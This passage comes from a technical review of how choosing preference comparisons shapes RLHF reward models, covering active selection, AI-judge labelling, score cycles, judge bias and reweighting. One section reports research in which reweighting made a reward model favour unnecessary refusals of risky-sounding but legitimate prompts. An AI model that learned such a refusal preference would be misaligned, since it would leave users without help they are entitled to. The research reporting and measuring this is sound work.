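It may therefore be better to make labellers more attentive than to buy more labels. If spending twice as long on each pair doubled labellers' attention, each label would cost twice as much but carry up to four times the information. Nobody has shown that attention rises in proportion to time, although giving annotators search engines and better notes did produce more useful labels for Skywork-Reward-V2. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on comparisons that matter for safety, where a missed flaw is more plausible than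 a true tie.

### What response times reveal

A label alone doesn't show whether two options are tied or the person missed a difference, but the time the person takes to answer might help. Xing tested part of this idea on existing data from 25 people who made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference for every choice, which is rarely possible with written answers.

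People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally close to the target, falling to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, which is small but much more than the choice itself provided.

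Some people also noticed the same difference much more reliably than others. The slope relating the true difference to their choices, which corresponds to $\beta$, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Because information depends on the square of $\beta$, one label on a close pair from the most sensitive person gave about as much information as 36 labels from the least sensitive.

The task was perceptual, and everything relevant was visible on the screen. A labeller who misses a false claim in a long answer might hesitate, as they would over a tie, or might choose quickly and confidently for the wrong reason. Response times could still help identify careless labelling or pairs worth a second look, but this experiment doesn't test whether they can help find flaws that labellers miss.

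### Questions that people can answer

Robotics researchers ran into the problem of close pairs earlier. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot whose only information is that a person wants it to move at between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would divide this range in half, but the person can't tell those two speeds apart.

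Volume removal, a popular method at the time, chose the question whose answer would rule out the most possible preferences. The team proved that its objective is highest when the two options are identical. Either answer then has a 50% chance whatever the person wants, and the method wrongly counts this as ruling out half of the possibilities. They used information gain instead, as in BALD, to avoid questions that the person would find hard to answer. They also subtracted a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, so the robot stops when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty.

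Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulations, and twelve tried them with a real robot. They found the information-gain questions easier to answer in all three settings. In the simulations, the team also asked about the results, and people preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions. However, the user study didn't include random questions for comparison, and simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on random ones.

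This approach accounts for close pairs but not for hidden differences. It assumes that people see the whole difference between two options, so it treats a comparison as easy even when one option has a large but well-hidden flaw. The team also tested allowing "about equal" as an answer, which reduced wrong answers in simulations. In preference labelling, people might give that answer both when the options are tied and when they have missed a difference.

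Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) used a language model in *MAPLE* to judge whether a person could answer a question. Their system learns a person's preferences from written instructions and from choices between two options, such as driving routes. It ranks possible questions by uncertainty, then goes down the list until the language model, given feedback on earlier questions, rates one as answerable.

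In the route-planning task, a simulated person could answer about 64% of all questions but only 43% of those picked for uncertainty. Screening raised this to 58%, so the picked questions were still harder to answer than random ones. The learned preferences were also clearly more accurate with screening.

A simple formula explains why the screen didn't do better. If a share $a$ of the candidates is answerable, and the screen accepts a share $s$ of the answerable ones and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the others, then with a long enough list of candidates

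$$\text{share answerable after screening} = \frac{as}{as + (1-a)f}$$

The language model accepted 72% of answerable questions and 38% of unanswerable ones. If 43% of the questions it screens are answerable, the formula gives 59% among those it accepts, close to the actual result. With the whole pool's 64%, the formula would have given 77%. Most of the possible benefit was lost because the uncertainty rule had put the hardest questions at the top of the list.

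In a second task, a simulated household, only about 20% of the picked questions were answerable, and screening produced just two or three more answers over 30 questions. In both tasks, the simulated person was designed to decline when two routes or behaviours were too similar on the things that mattered most, so the unanswerable questions were close calls. With real labellers, a screen might also remove comparisons whose differences are important but hard to see. Judging those may take an expert or more time.

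### A second label or a new comparison

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for another label on a pair that already has one, or for a label on a new pair. Suppose labellers choose the better answer 73% of the time. Three labels on three different pairs give 0.16 bits each about which answer is better, or 0.48 bits in total. Three labels on one pair give 0.39 bits if training uses all three votes, and 0.32 if it uses only the majority. The majority is right 82% of the time, but the developer learns nothing about the other two pairs.

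Repeating labels can still be worthwhile if wrong labels are unusually harmful or if the developer needs a small, reliable set, for example to test a reward model. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) describes a method that chooses automatically between relabeling an example and labeling a new one. It combines a classifier's prediction with the labels collected so far, weighted by how trustworthy each source appears, and requests a label wherever the result is least certain. As an example accumulates labels, the method becomes less likely to request another, even if people disagree, because one more label would add little information.

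Goh and Mueller compared a rule that could request repeat labels with one that only labelled new examples, using robot sensor readings and simulated annotators who made random errors. Allowing repeats gave equal or better accuracy at every error rate, and the advantage grew as the annotators became less reliable. They concluded that repeats appear vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues (2014) had earlier taken a less favourable view of repeated labels, which Goh and Mueller attribute to the lack of a good method for choosing what to repeat.

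Repeated labels help most when errors are random, because random errors cancel out. In the crowdworker data from Totakura and colleagues, no worker chose the official category for 89 of the 3,000 news articles. One of these articles reported that currency traders had become more pessimistic about the dollar. The official category was "World", but nine people chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". More votes would not have produced the official label, which was arguably the mistake. People comparing answers could agree in the same way if they all missed a flaw in a fluent answer.

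Totakura and colleagues found that methods using repeated labels tended to beat methods that looked for the single best annotator. The difference was clearest for film plots, where labels were least reliable. A method called Incremental collected several labels for each text, so it added only about four texts per round, three of them correctly labelled. Random choice added 20 texts per round, 11 of them correctly labelled, but performed worse.

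But each model had already trained on 500 correctly labelled texts. Over ten rounds, random choice added about 86 wrong labels to this set, while Incremental added about 10. Incremental's advantage may come mostly from adding fewer errors to a clean starting set, so a project that starts with no labels, or with noisy ones, might benefit less. Label accuracy also can't be the whole explanation, because ActiveLab was among the best methods on news articles even though only 36% of the texts it picked were labelled correctly.

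Repeating every label is the most expensive option. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that majority voting further strains a limited budget, and proposes relabelling only the examples that seem both informative and mislabelled. For preference data, that would mean asking a second person when a reward model's confident prediction differs from the first label.

### People for some pairs, an AI judge for the rest

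Another way to stretch a budget is to let an AI judge label the easy comparisons and pay people only for the hard ones. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that limits the error rate. It sends examples with low uncertainty to a cheap language model, those with medium uncertainty to a slower reasoning model, and the rest to people. To set the two cut-offs, the method has people label a random sample, calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error for each pair of cut-offs, and chooses the cheapest pair that stays within the limit.

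On a set of mathematics problems, this approach cut labelling costs by 78.5% compared with using experts for every label, and kept errors below 5%. The guarantee assumes that human labels are correct, which is reasonable for mathematics with known answers but less so for preferences. If people labelled a fifth of all pairs and misjudged 30% of those, they would add six percentage points of error that the guarantee does not cover.

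Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this division of labour on preference data. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and scores both answers in each pair. If it gives the labelled winner a much lower score than the loser, GPT-4o's label is probably wrong.
3. The method reverses the most suspicious labels automatically and sends the next most suspicious pairs to people.
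4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. Doubtful AI labels are left out.
5. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data (about 9,700 comparisons). On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often the AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

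| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair, corrected | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| People on every pair, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The last two rows show a serious limitation. The experiment used stored human labels, which Xu and colleagues had corrected beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit data. They did this because human mistakes cluster among the same hard pairs that their method sends to people. But a developer who pays for only 6% of the human labels can't correct them this way, because the correction requires the full set. On HH-RLHF, the original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points, compared with 6.5 points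 after correction.

The comparison with random pairs also mixes the effects of selection and training. RLTHF repeated its human labels in the training data and left out doubtful AI labels, whereas the random baseline seems simply to have added its human labels to GPT-4o's. In a test on HH-RLHF that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with both steps, but only to 75.8% without them. Since selection achieved little on its own, a fair test would use both steps with the random pairs too.

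Liu and colleagues gave many of the difficult pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 to AI judges, guided by a smaller, carefully checked set of human labels. This approach depends less on people judging the hardest pairs quickly, but it requires AI judges that can apply the human examples correctly.

Either arrangement can miss errors that an AI judge makes confidently, including consistent biases, because those labels don't look suspicious. RLTHF has people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from its most confident group, which would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a rarer mistake. A random sample of all pairs, like the one HyPAC uses to set its cut-offs, gives a better estimate of how often the judge is confidently wrong, if people have enough time and information to judge those pairs well.

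## Does the choice of comparisons change which values are learned?

So far, choosing comparisons has mainly been a way to reduce the number of labels needed, but it can also change which values a reward model learns. If one score per answer can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly training finds those scores. Otherwise, it affects which scores training finds, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

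Both parts of this result have mathematical proofs, but the experimental evidence is mostly limited to reward models. Few experiments examine whether such shifts carry over to a language model. The closest case is the test by Geng and colleagues, in which a language model learned to overuse headings from pairs chosen for a difference in headings.

### When one score fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model amounts to minimizing

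$$\sum_{A,B} s_{AB}\; D\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,\hat p_{AB}\big)$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons between answers A and B, and these shares make up the comparison distribution. $p_{AB}$ is the real chance that a person prefers A, and $\hat p_{AB}$ is the chance predicted from the scores. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction is right and grows as it gets worse.

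If some set of scores makes every prediction right, every $D$ is zero and the shares don't matter. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and training tends to leave the larger errors on pairs with small shares. The same thing happens if such scores exist but the reward model is too limited to represent them.

Even when one score fits, the guarantee covers only pairs that appear in the data. Suppose labellers compare formal answers only with other formal answers, and casual answers with other casual ones. Adding ten points to every casual answer's score would not change any prediction for these pairs, so the labels can't show which style people prefer. The reward model will still score both styles, but the gap between them will depend on how the network happens to generalize.

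A chain of comparisons can connect two answers that nobody has compared directly, but long chains are inefficient. If labellers compare each of ten answers only with the next one, the estimated difference between the first and the last is the sum of nine estimates, and its standard error is about three times that of a single step. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that govern how fast the scores improve: how well the comparisons connect the answers, and how clearly people prefer one answer to the other (the margin).

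A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect anyone's values, however. Pukdee and colleagues also show that one score always fits if one source writes all the preferred answers and another source independently writes all the rejected ones. An answer's score is then

$$r = \log\frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

where $p_+$ is the chance that the first source writes that answer and $p_-$ is the chance that the second does. The DeltaQwen rule in ActiveUltraFeedback produces data of this kind, because the large Qwen model's answer always beats the small one's. A reward model trained on it learns how much more likely an answer is to come from the large model. That overlaps with quality, but it depends entirely on which two models the developer paired.

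### When no single score fits

People with perfectly consistent preferences can still produce votes that no scores can match. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three answers. Call the answers frank, tactful and brief, and suppose the three people rank them as follows, from best to worst:

- Frank, tactful, brief
- Tactful, brief, frank
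- Brief, frank, tactful

Two of the three people prefer frank to tactful, two prefer tactful to brief, and two prefer brief to frank. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because frank would have to score above tactful, tactful above brief, and brief above frank.

If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. If 60% of the comparisons are between the frank and tactful answers and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the frank answer scores highest, the brief one second and the tactful one lowest. The tactful answer scores highest if 60% of the comparisons are between tactful and brief, and the brief answer scores highest if 60% are between brief and frank. The three people's preferences are the same in every case, so the developer's choice of comparisons determines which answer the reward model scores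 highest.

Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. In their setting, both answers in each pair are independent draws from one distribution, $\pi$. The best-fitting scores then satisfy

$$P(y \succ \pi) = P_{\text{BT}}(y \succ \pi)$$

for every answer $y$ that $\pi$ can produce. The left side is how often people really prefer $y$ to a random answer from $\pi$, and the right side is how often the scores predict that they will. So the scores get each answer's average win rate right, but they can be wrong about particular opponents.

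Suppose the scores are wrong about how often A beats B. If B appears more often in the data, that error counts for more in A's average, so the old scores no longer give the right average and training has to find new ones. This is the idea behind their Theorem 2, which states that if no Bradley-Terry scores match people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

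### The same votes, two rankings

A reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. For a small number $e$, people's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that they choose the better answer, are $e$ for A over B, $5e$ for B over C and $e$ for A over C. If $e$ is 0.1, people prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, B to C 62.2% and A to C 52.5%. Votes like these could arise if labellers notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences.

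One score per answer fits exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $e + 5e - e = 5e$. The scores have to absorb this mismatch of $5e$. When the log-odds are small, training is close to a weighted least-squares fit, which spreads the mismatch over the three pairs in inverse proportion to their shares of the comparisons. The resulting difference between the scores of A and B is

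$$r_A - r_B \approx e - 5e \times \frac{1/s_{AB}}{1/s_{AB} + 1/s_{BC} + 1/s_{AC}}$$

With equal shares, a third of the mismatch, or about $1.67e$, falls on each pair. People favour A over B by only $e$, so B ends up $0.67e$ ahead. Xing works out only this case. The other rows of the table are new calculations with the same formula.

| A–B share | B–C share | A–C share | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
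| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −0.67e |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | +0.29e |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | +0.23e |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | −1.35e |

If the other two pairs split the remaining comparisons equally, the order flips once more than half of all comparisons are A–B. Extra labels in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's ranking, whether or not that ranking is correct.

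The last two rows resemble selection rules discussed earlier. Uncertainty sampling would concentrate on the two pairs with the closest votes, and here it would put A first. A rule that selects pairs with clear winners would concentrate on B–C and put B further ahead. With other vote margins, uncertainty sampling could be the rule that gets the order wrong, so the example doesn't show that either rule is better in general.

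### How well one score fits real votes

Xing also tested whether one score per model could explain real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The original data had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that giving each model a single score can't represent it. In simulations where such scores fully determined the log-odds, noise produced an average of 2.5% cyclic variation and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. So a single score per model probably doesn't describe these votes exactly.

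The misfit is small, though. After a rough correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, which corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in a predicted win rate near 50%. Errors of that size would mainly matter for models that are nearly tied. The result also depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of the votes. Counting each tie as half a win for each model weakened the evidence to p = 0.06, and it weakened further when Xing included pairs with fewer votes.

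The votes also combine many people and prompts, so the loops could come from differences between users or topics. The scores are also for whole models, while a reward model scores individual answers. Testing whether a single score fits individual answers would require many votes on the same pairs of answers, which most preference datasets lack.

### Near-duplicate answers

A developer can unintentionally shift the comparison distribution by adding near-copies of existing answers. In the earlier example, suppose the pool gains a second brief answer that everyone values the same as the first, and labellers compare every pair equally often. Tactful beats each brief answer two thirds of the time, and frank loses to each two thirds of the time. Averaged over the other three answers, tactful now wins 56% of the time, each brief answer 50% and frank 44%, so adding the copy moves tactful from a three-way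 tie into first place.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method is vulnerable to this problem. When every pair gets equal weight, the method ranks answers by their average win rate, as the Borda count voting system does. Researchers have long known that extra copies of a candidate can change who wins a Borda election.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original, so the other answers' weights barely change. In the example, the two brief answers would share the weight that one had before, and the three-way tie would return. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with this weighting,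 adding a copy changes the scores by less than any chosen amount if the copy is close enough to the original.

They tested the method with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, a standard reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After they added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. With the weights, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same.

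Procaccia and colleagues built their data to show the problem, and no people took part. They don't claim to know how common near-duplicates are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas an answer written by a language model often appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar answers to get around this.

The weights could also cause problems. The guarantee assumes that people value nearby answers almost equally, but two answers can have nearly the same wording and opposite meanings. An odd answer far from all the others would get a large weight, because a large part of the space lies closest to it. BAL-PM's bonus for novel prompts has a similar weakness.

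### Judge errors that stop cancelling out

Selection can also change what a reward model learns from a flawed AI judge. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers. On factual questions, a judge overestimates the chance that a person prefers the long answer by 0.2, and on creative tasks it underestimates that chance by 0.2. If half of the comparisons are factual and half creative, the errors cancel out. If a selection rule picks 80% factual questions, the average error is

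$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = +0.12$$

The judge now chooses the long answer 62% of the time. A reward model that treats length the same way for every prompt would give long answers an advantage of about 0.5 points, although people don't prefer long answers overall.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, describe this effect for any mix of comparisons. The quantity that pulls the learned scores away from people's is

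$$b = \sum_i s_i\, \delta_i\, X_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of comparisons of kind $i$, $\delta_i$ is the judge's error on them, and $X_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. A developer can check the judge on a random sample, find that $b$ is zero, and then make it nonzero by selecting comparisons.

Choosing equal numbers of each kind of comparison doesn't guarantee that the judge's errors cancel out. In one of their examples, the judge is 0.1 too favourable to the first answer on three kinds of comparison, with feature differences of 3, 2 and −1. The errors cancel out when these kinds make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the comparisons, but equal shares give $b = 2/15$.

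Their remedy is to estimate the judge's errors together with people's scores. People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the judge's choices follow the same model with an extra term for its errors. A small set of human labels helps to tell the two apart. The selection rule, called nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), values a set of comparisons by the information

$$I = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

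$A$ is the information the labels would provide about people's scores if the judge's errors were known. $D$ is the information about those errors, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap. If a change in people's scores would affect the labels in the same way as a change in the judge's errors, the two changes can't be distinguished from the labels, and the second term removes that part of the information. NAOD also gives more weight to the scores that would most affect which answers a language model writes.

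Du and colleagues tested it on stored Chatbot Arena data, using human votes and labels from 17 AI judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret measures how much worse the model's choice of answers would be with the learned scores than with reference scores fitted to separate human votes. The table gives averages over all judges and label counts.

| How comparisons were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
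|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Like NAOD, but without subtracting the overlap | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the same rule without the overlap term, and 59% lower than with random choice. Choosing the most uncertain comparisons did worse than adding no labels. However, NAOD predicted held-out human votes only 0.05 percentage points more accurately than random choice. The regret figures were also calculated from the scores, without training a language model on them.

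The method needs a good description of the judge's errors. Du and colleagues learned it from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, and they don't count these in the budgets. In a simulation with too few earlier comparisons, NAOD did worse than the rule that ignores the overlap. In another simulation, leaving the judge's errors out of the model made the loss about 40 times as large. But when the model was flexible enough to explain every label as a judge error, the judge's labels provided no information about people.

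### Undoing the selection with weights

Statisticians have a standard correction for uneven sampling, which is to count each example less if the selection rule was more likely to pick it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapted this idea to active selection. If the pool has $N$ examples, the developer labels $M$ of them, and the rule picked the $m$-th with probability $q$, its weight is

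$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q} - 1\right)$$

With random choice, every weight is 1. In a pool much larger than the number of labels, the weight is close to $1/(Nq)$, so an example with five times the average chance of selection counts a fifth as much. The other terms are needed because the rule can't pick the same example twice. With these weights, for any fixed model, the weighted average loss on the picked examples has the same expected value as the average loss on randomly chosen examples.

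This correction works only if every comparison in the pool has some chance of selection, but most acquisition rules always take the highest-scoring one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, though the weights can then become extreme. Suppose the pool has 100,000 comparisons, and the algorithm picks at random 10% of the time and takes the top-scoring comparison otherwise. A top-scoring comparison then has a weight of about 0.00001 and any other a weight of about 10, so the comparisons chosen for their scores barely affect the corrected fit. The weights are less extreme if a higher score raises a comparison's chance of selection without guaranteeing it.

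In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the correction improved linear regression but often made no difference to neural networks or made them worse. They attribute this to overfitting. A large network can fit its training examples too closely, and training on unusually informative examples partly counteracts that, so correcting for the selection also removes this benefit. They did not test preference data. Many selection experiments use reward models that train only a small network on fixed features, and the correction might suit those better than reward models in which every parameter changes.

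The weights can restore only the mix of comparisons in the pool, which may itself be lopsided. If no single score fits people's preferences, no mix is neutral, and the developer has to decide which comparisons should matter most. A reasonable choice is the requests that users send, paired with answers that the current model might write, because errors in scoring those answers will affect the model's behaviour.

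No weighting can recover how strongly people feel, either. Suppose one person scores answer A 10 points above B, and another scores B 1 point above A. One of them, chosen at random, would pick A about 63% of the time, and A's average lead is 4.5 points. If the first person scored A 100 points above B instead, the votes would be practically the same, but the average lead would be 49.5 points. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with unlimited votes, any method's result can be arbitrarily far from the average of two people's scores.

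A cheaper precaution is to have people label a random sample of the pool and keep it out of training. This can show whether selection has made the scores less accurate on ordinary comparisons, though it doesn't correct them. At 50 cents a label, a sample of 1,000 comparisons costs $500 and is enough to measure an accuracy of about 73% to within 3 percentage points. If a kind of comparison makes up 5% of the pool, the sample would contain only about 50 examples of it and the margin would be 12 points, so the developer would need extra labels for rare but important cases.

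### Predicting preferences without scores

The learned values depend on which comparisons are labeled because each answer gets a single score, so another remedy is to drop the scores. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. It can learn that people prefer a frank answer to a tactful one, a tactful answer to a brief one, and a brief answer to a frank one. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, each prediction depends only on how people judge that pair, so changing how often the pair appears doesn't change the prediction.

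Without scores, there may be no best answer to train the language model toward. Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. In the example, the model would give each of the three answers a third of the time. Collecting slightly more comparisons between the frank and tactful answers than between the other pairs would not change this result, but a model trained with a score-based method and no penalty for drift would start giving the frank answer every time.

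The theory describes what happens with unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, a preference model has to generalize from the pairs people labelled, so the choice of pairs still affects where it makes mistakes. Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarize text with this method and had another AI model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries with those from standard RLHF. This evaluation measures the method's overall performance but doesn't test whether it is less sensitive to the choice of comparisons.

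### Changing the mix on purpose

If the mix of comparisons affects which answers a reward model scores highly, a developer can change the mix to remove an unwanted preference. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, built on Gemma 2, that favoured long and heavily formatted answers. The model was trained on 74,508 comparisons from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a collection with labels from several public sources.

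They measured the problem with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same content in different styles. In its Easy comparisons, the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one. In its Hard comparisons, the worse answer is. The method has three steps:

1. Sample many slightly altered versions of the trained reward model and record how the loss on each training pair rises and falls together with the loss on each part of RM-Bench. This gives an estimate of how extra weight on that pair would change each part.
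2. Calculate the smallest change in the weights that should lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss by the desired amounts.
3. Train the reward model again with the new weights. If a weight comes out negative, reverse that pair's label and use the weight without its sign.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
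|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy ones fell by 14.0. The overall average barely moved, so a developer who looked only at it would miss a large change in which responses the reward model scores higher.

The new weights also unintentionally made the reward model much more likely to favour unnecessary refusals. On RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for prompts that sound risky but should get a helpful answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which the labelled winner was a full answer at least twice as long as the rejected refusal. Because the method was counteracting length, it had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27.

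When the team set those weights back to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. This is direct evidence from a large trained reward model that a small class of comparisons can determine whether it prefers helping or refusing. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison distribution, because about 27% of those pairs had negative weights, which also reversed their labels and trained the model to prefer the refusal.

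A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, almost avoided the problem with refusals. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, while the simpler target lowered it by 1.4. The simpler target's weights also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2 without being recalculated, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points.

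Calculating the effects of all the training pairs took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. At $4 an hour, that cost about $8,000, enough to buy about 16,000 human labels at 50 cents each. Reusing the weights for several models would spread the cost.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so gains on entirely new tests could be smaller. They did not train a language model with the reweighted reward model, so we don't know whether such a model would give shorter answers or refuse more often.

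## Whose views and which subjects does selection leave out?

Choosing comparisons can remove some people and subjects from the training data almost entirely. A rule that selects comparisons with uncertain outcomes can miss those that the reward model confidently gets wrong. A filter that keeps only comparisons people agree on removes contested questions. One that relies on an existing model's scores may pass on that model's preferences.

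Researchers have measured how removing disagreement affects a language model and how the preferences in a dataset affect a reward model. But the evidence on selecting examples by uncertainty comes from classifiers, as does most of the evidence on choosing labellers, so applying it to preference training is an inference.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose the first comparisons come mostly from people who like blunt advice. The reward model then predicts that a blunt answer has a 95% chance of beating a gentle one, whatever the subject. If people asking about a bereavement actually prefer the gentle answer 70% of the time, the model is badly wrong about them. But uncertainty sampling skips these comparisons because the model's prediction is close to certain. BALD would skip them too if every model in its ensemble made the same mistake.

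In *D-CALM*, Hassan and Alikhani (2023) warn that a classifier can become "confidently wrong" in this way. In one experiment, classifiers learned to identify which group a hateful text attacked. After one round of uncertainty sampling, the selected texts included on average more than 25 attacking Jews and fewer than five attacking people of colour. Random selection also found few texts about the smallest groups, so the makeup of the pool explains part of the gap.

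Their remedy sorts the texts into clusters by similarity and measures the classifier's accuracy in each cluster. It then divides a batch of $N$ labels according to the error rates:

$$\text{labels for cluster } i = N \times \frac{1-A_i}{\sum_j (1-A_j)}$$

Here $A_i$ is the accuracy in cluster $i$. If a classifier is right on 90% of one cluster and 60% of another, the first gets 10 of a batch of 50 labels and the second gets 40. Within each cluster, the method picks uncertain texts but spreads them out. The method found twice as many texts about people of colour as uncertainty sampling. Across eight datasets and five label budgets, it beat random choice in 33 of 40 tests with a BERT classifier.

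However, the method's budgets of 100 to 300 labels don't include the 500 to 2,400 already labelled texts it used to measure accuracy. A developer would need a similar labelled sample to find a reward model's confident mistakes. Clustering by text also can't separate people who ask the same question but want different answers.

An earlier study, Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, looked at groups for which a classifier is unusually uncertain. Its measure is

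$$\text{uncertainty bias} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{certain} \mid \text{in the group})}{P(\text{certain} \mid \text{outside the group})}$$

A prediction counts as certain if its confidence is at least the pool's median. If 40% of predictions are certain for one group and 60% for everyone else, the bias is 0.33.

Phillips and colleagues used uncertainty sampling in predicting whether people arrested in Florida would be arrested again. They started from 150 random sets of 400 labels, and uncertainty sampling added 1,500 more to each. Within each racial group, a higher bias at the start tended to mean a higher bias at the end. Predictions remained least certain for Black people, although they were the largest group in the data.

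Uncertainty sampling should select examples from such groups more often, so they are not the ones it leaves out. The gap may persist because the recorded facts predict some people's outcomes poorly, which more labels can't fix. Uncertainty bias also misses confident mistakes, because it would be low for a group that the classifier confidently misjudges.

### Contested comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as contested if people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a clear preference. They found that 39% of pairs were contested in MultiPref, which had four labellers per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five.

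A split vote can come from mistakes as well as from people wanting different things. If four people each pick the better answer 73% of the time and otherwise make random mistakes, they will split on 71% of pairs. The researchers therefore read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
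| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved personal taste or an unclear prompt. Most were about style, so losing them might matter little. But many of those in MultiPref were about refusals, so keeping only the comparisons that labelers agree on would remove some of the ones that matter most for safety.

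Some of the variation is also within one person's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The search included only large differences, so it can't show how common such changes are.

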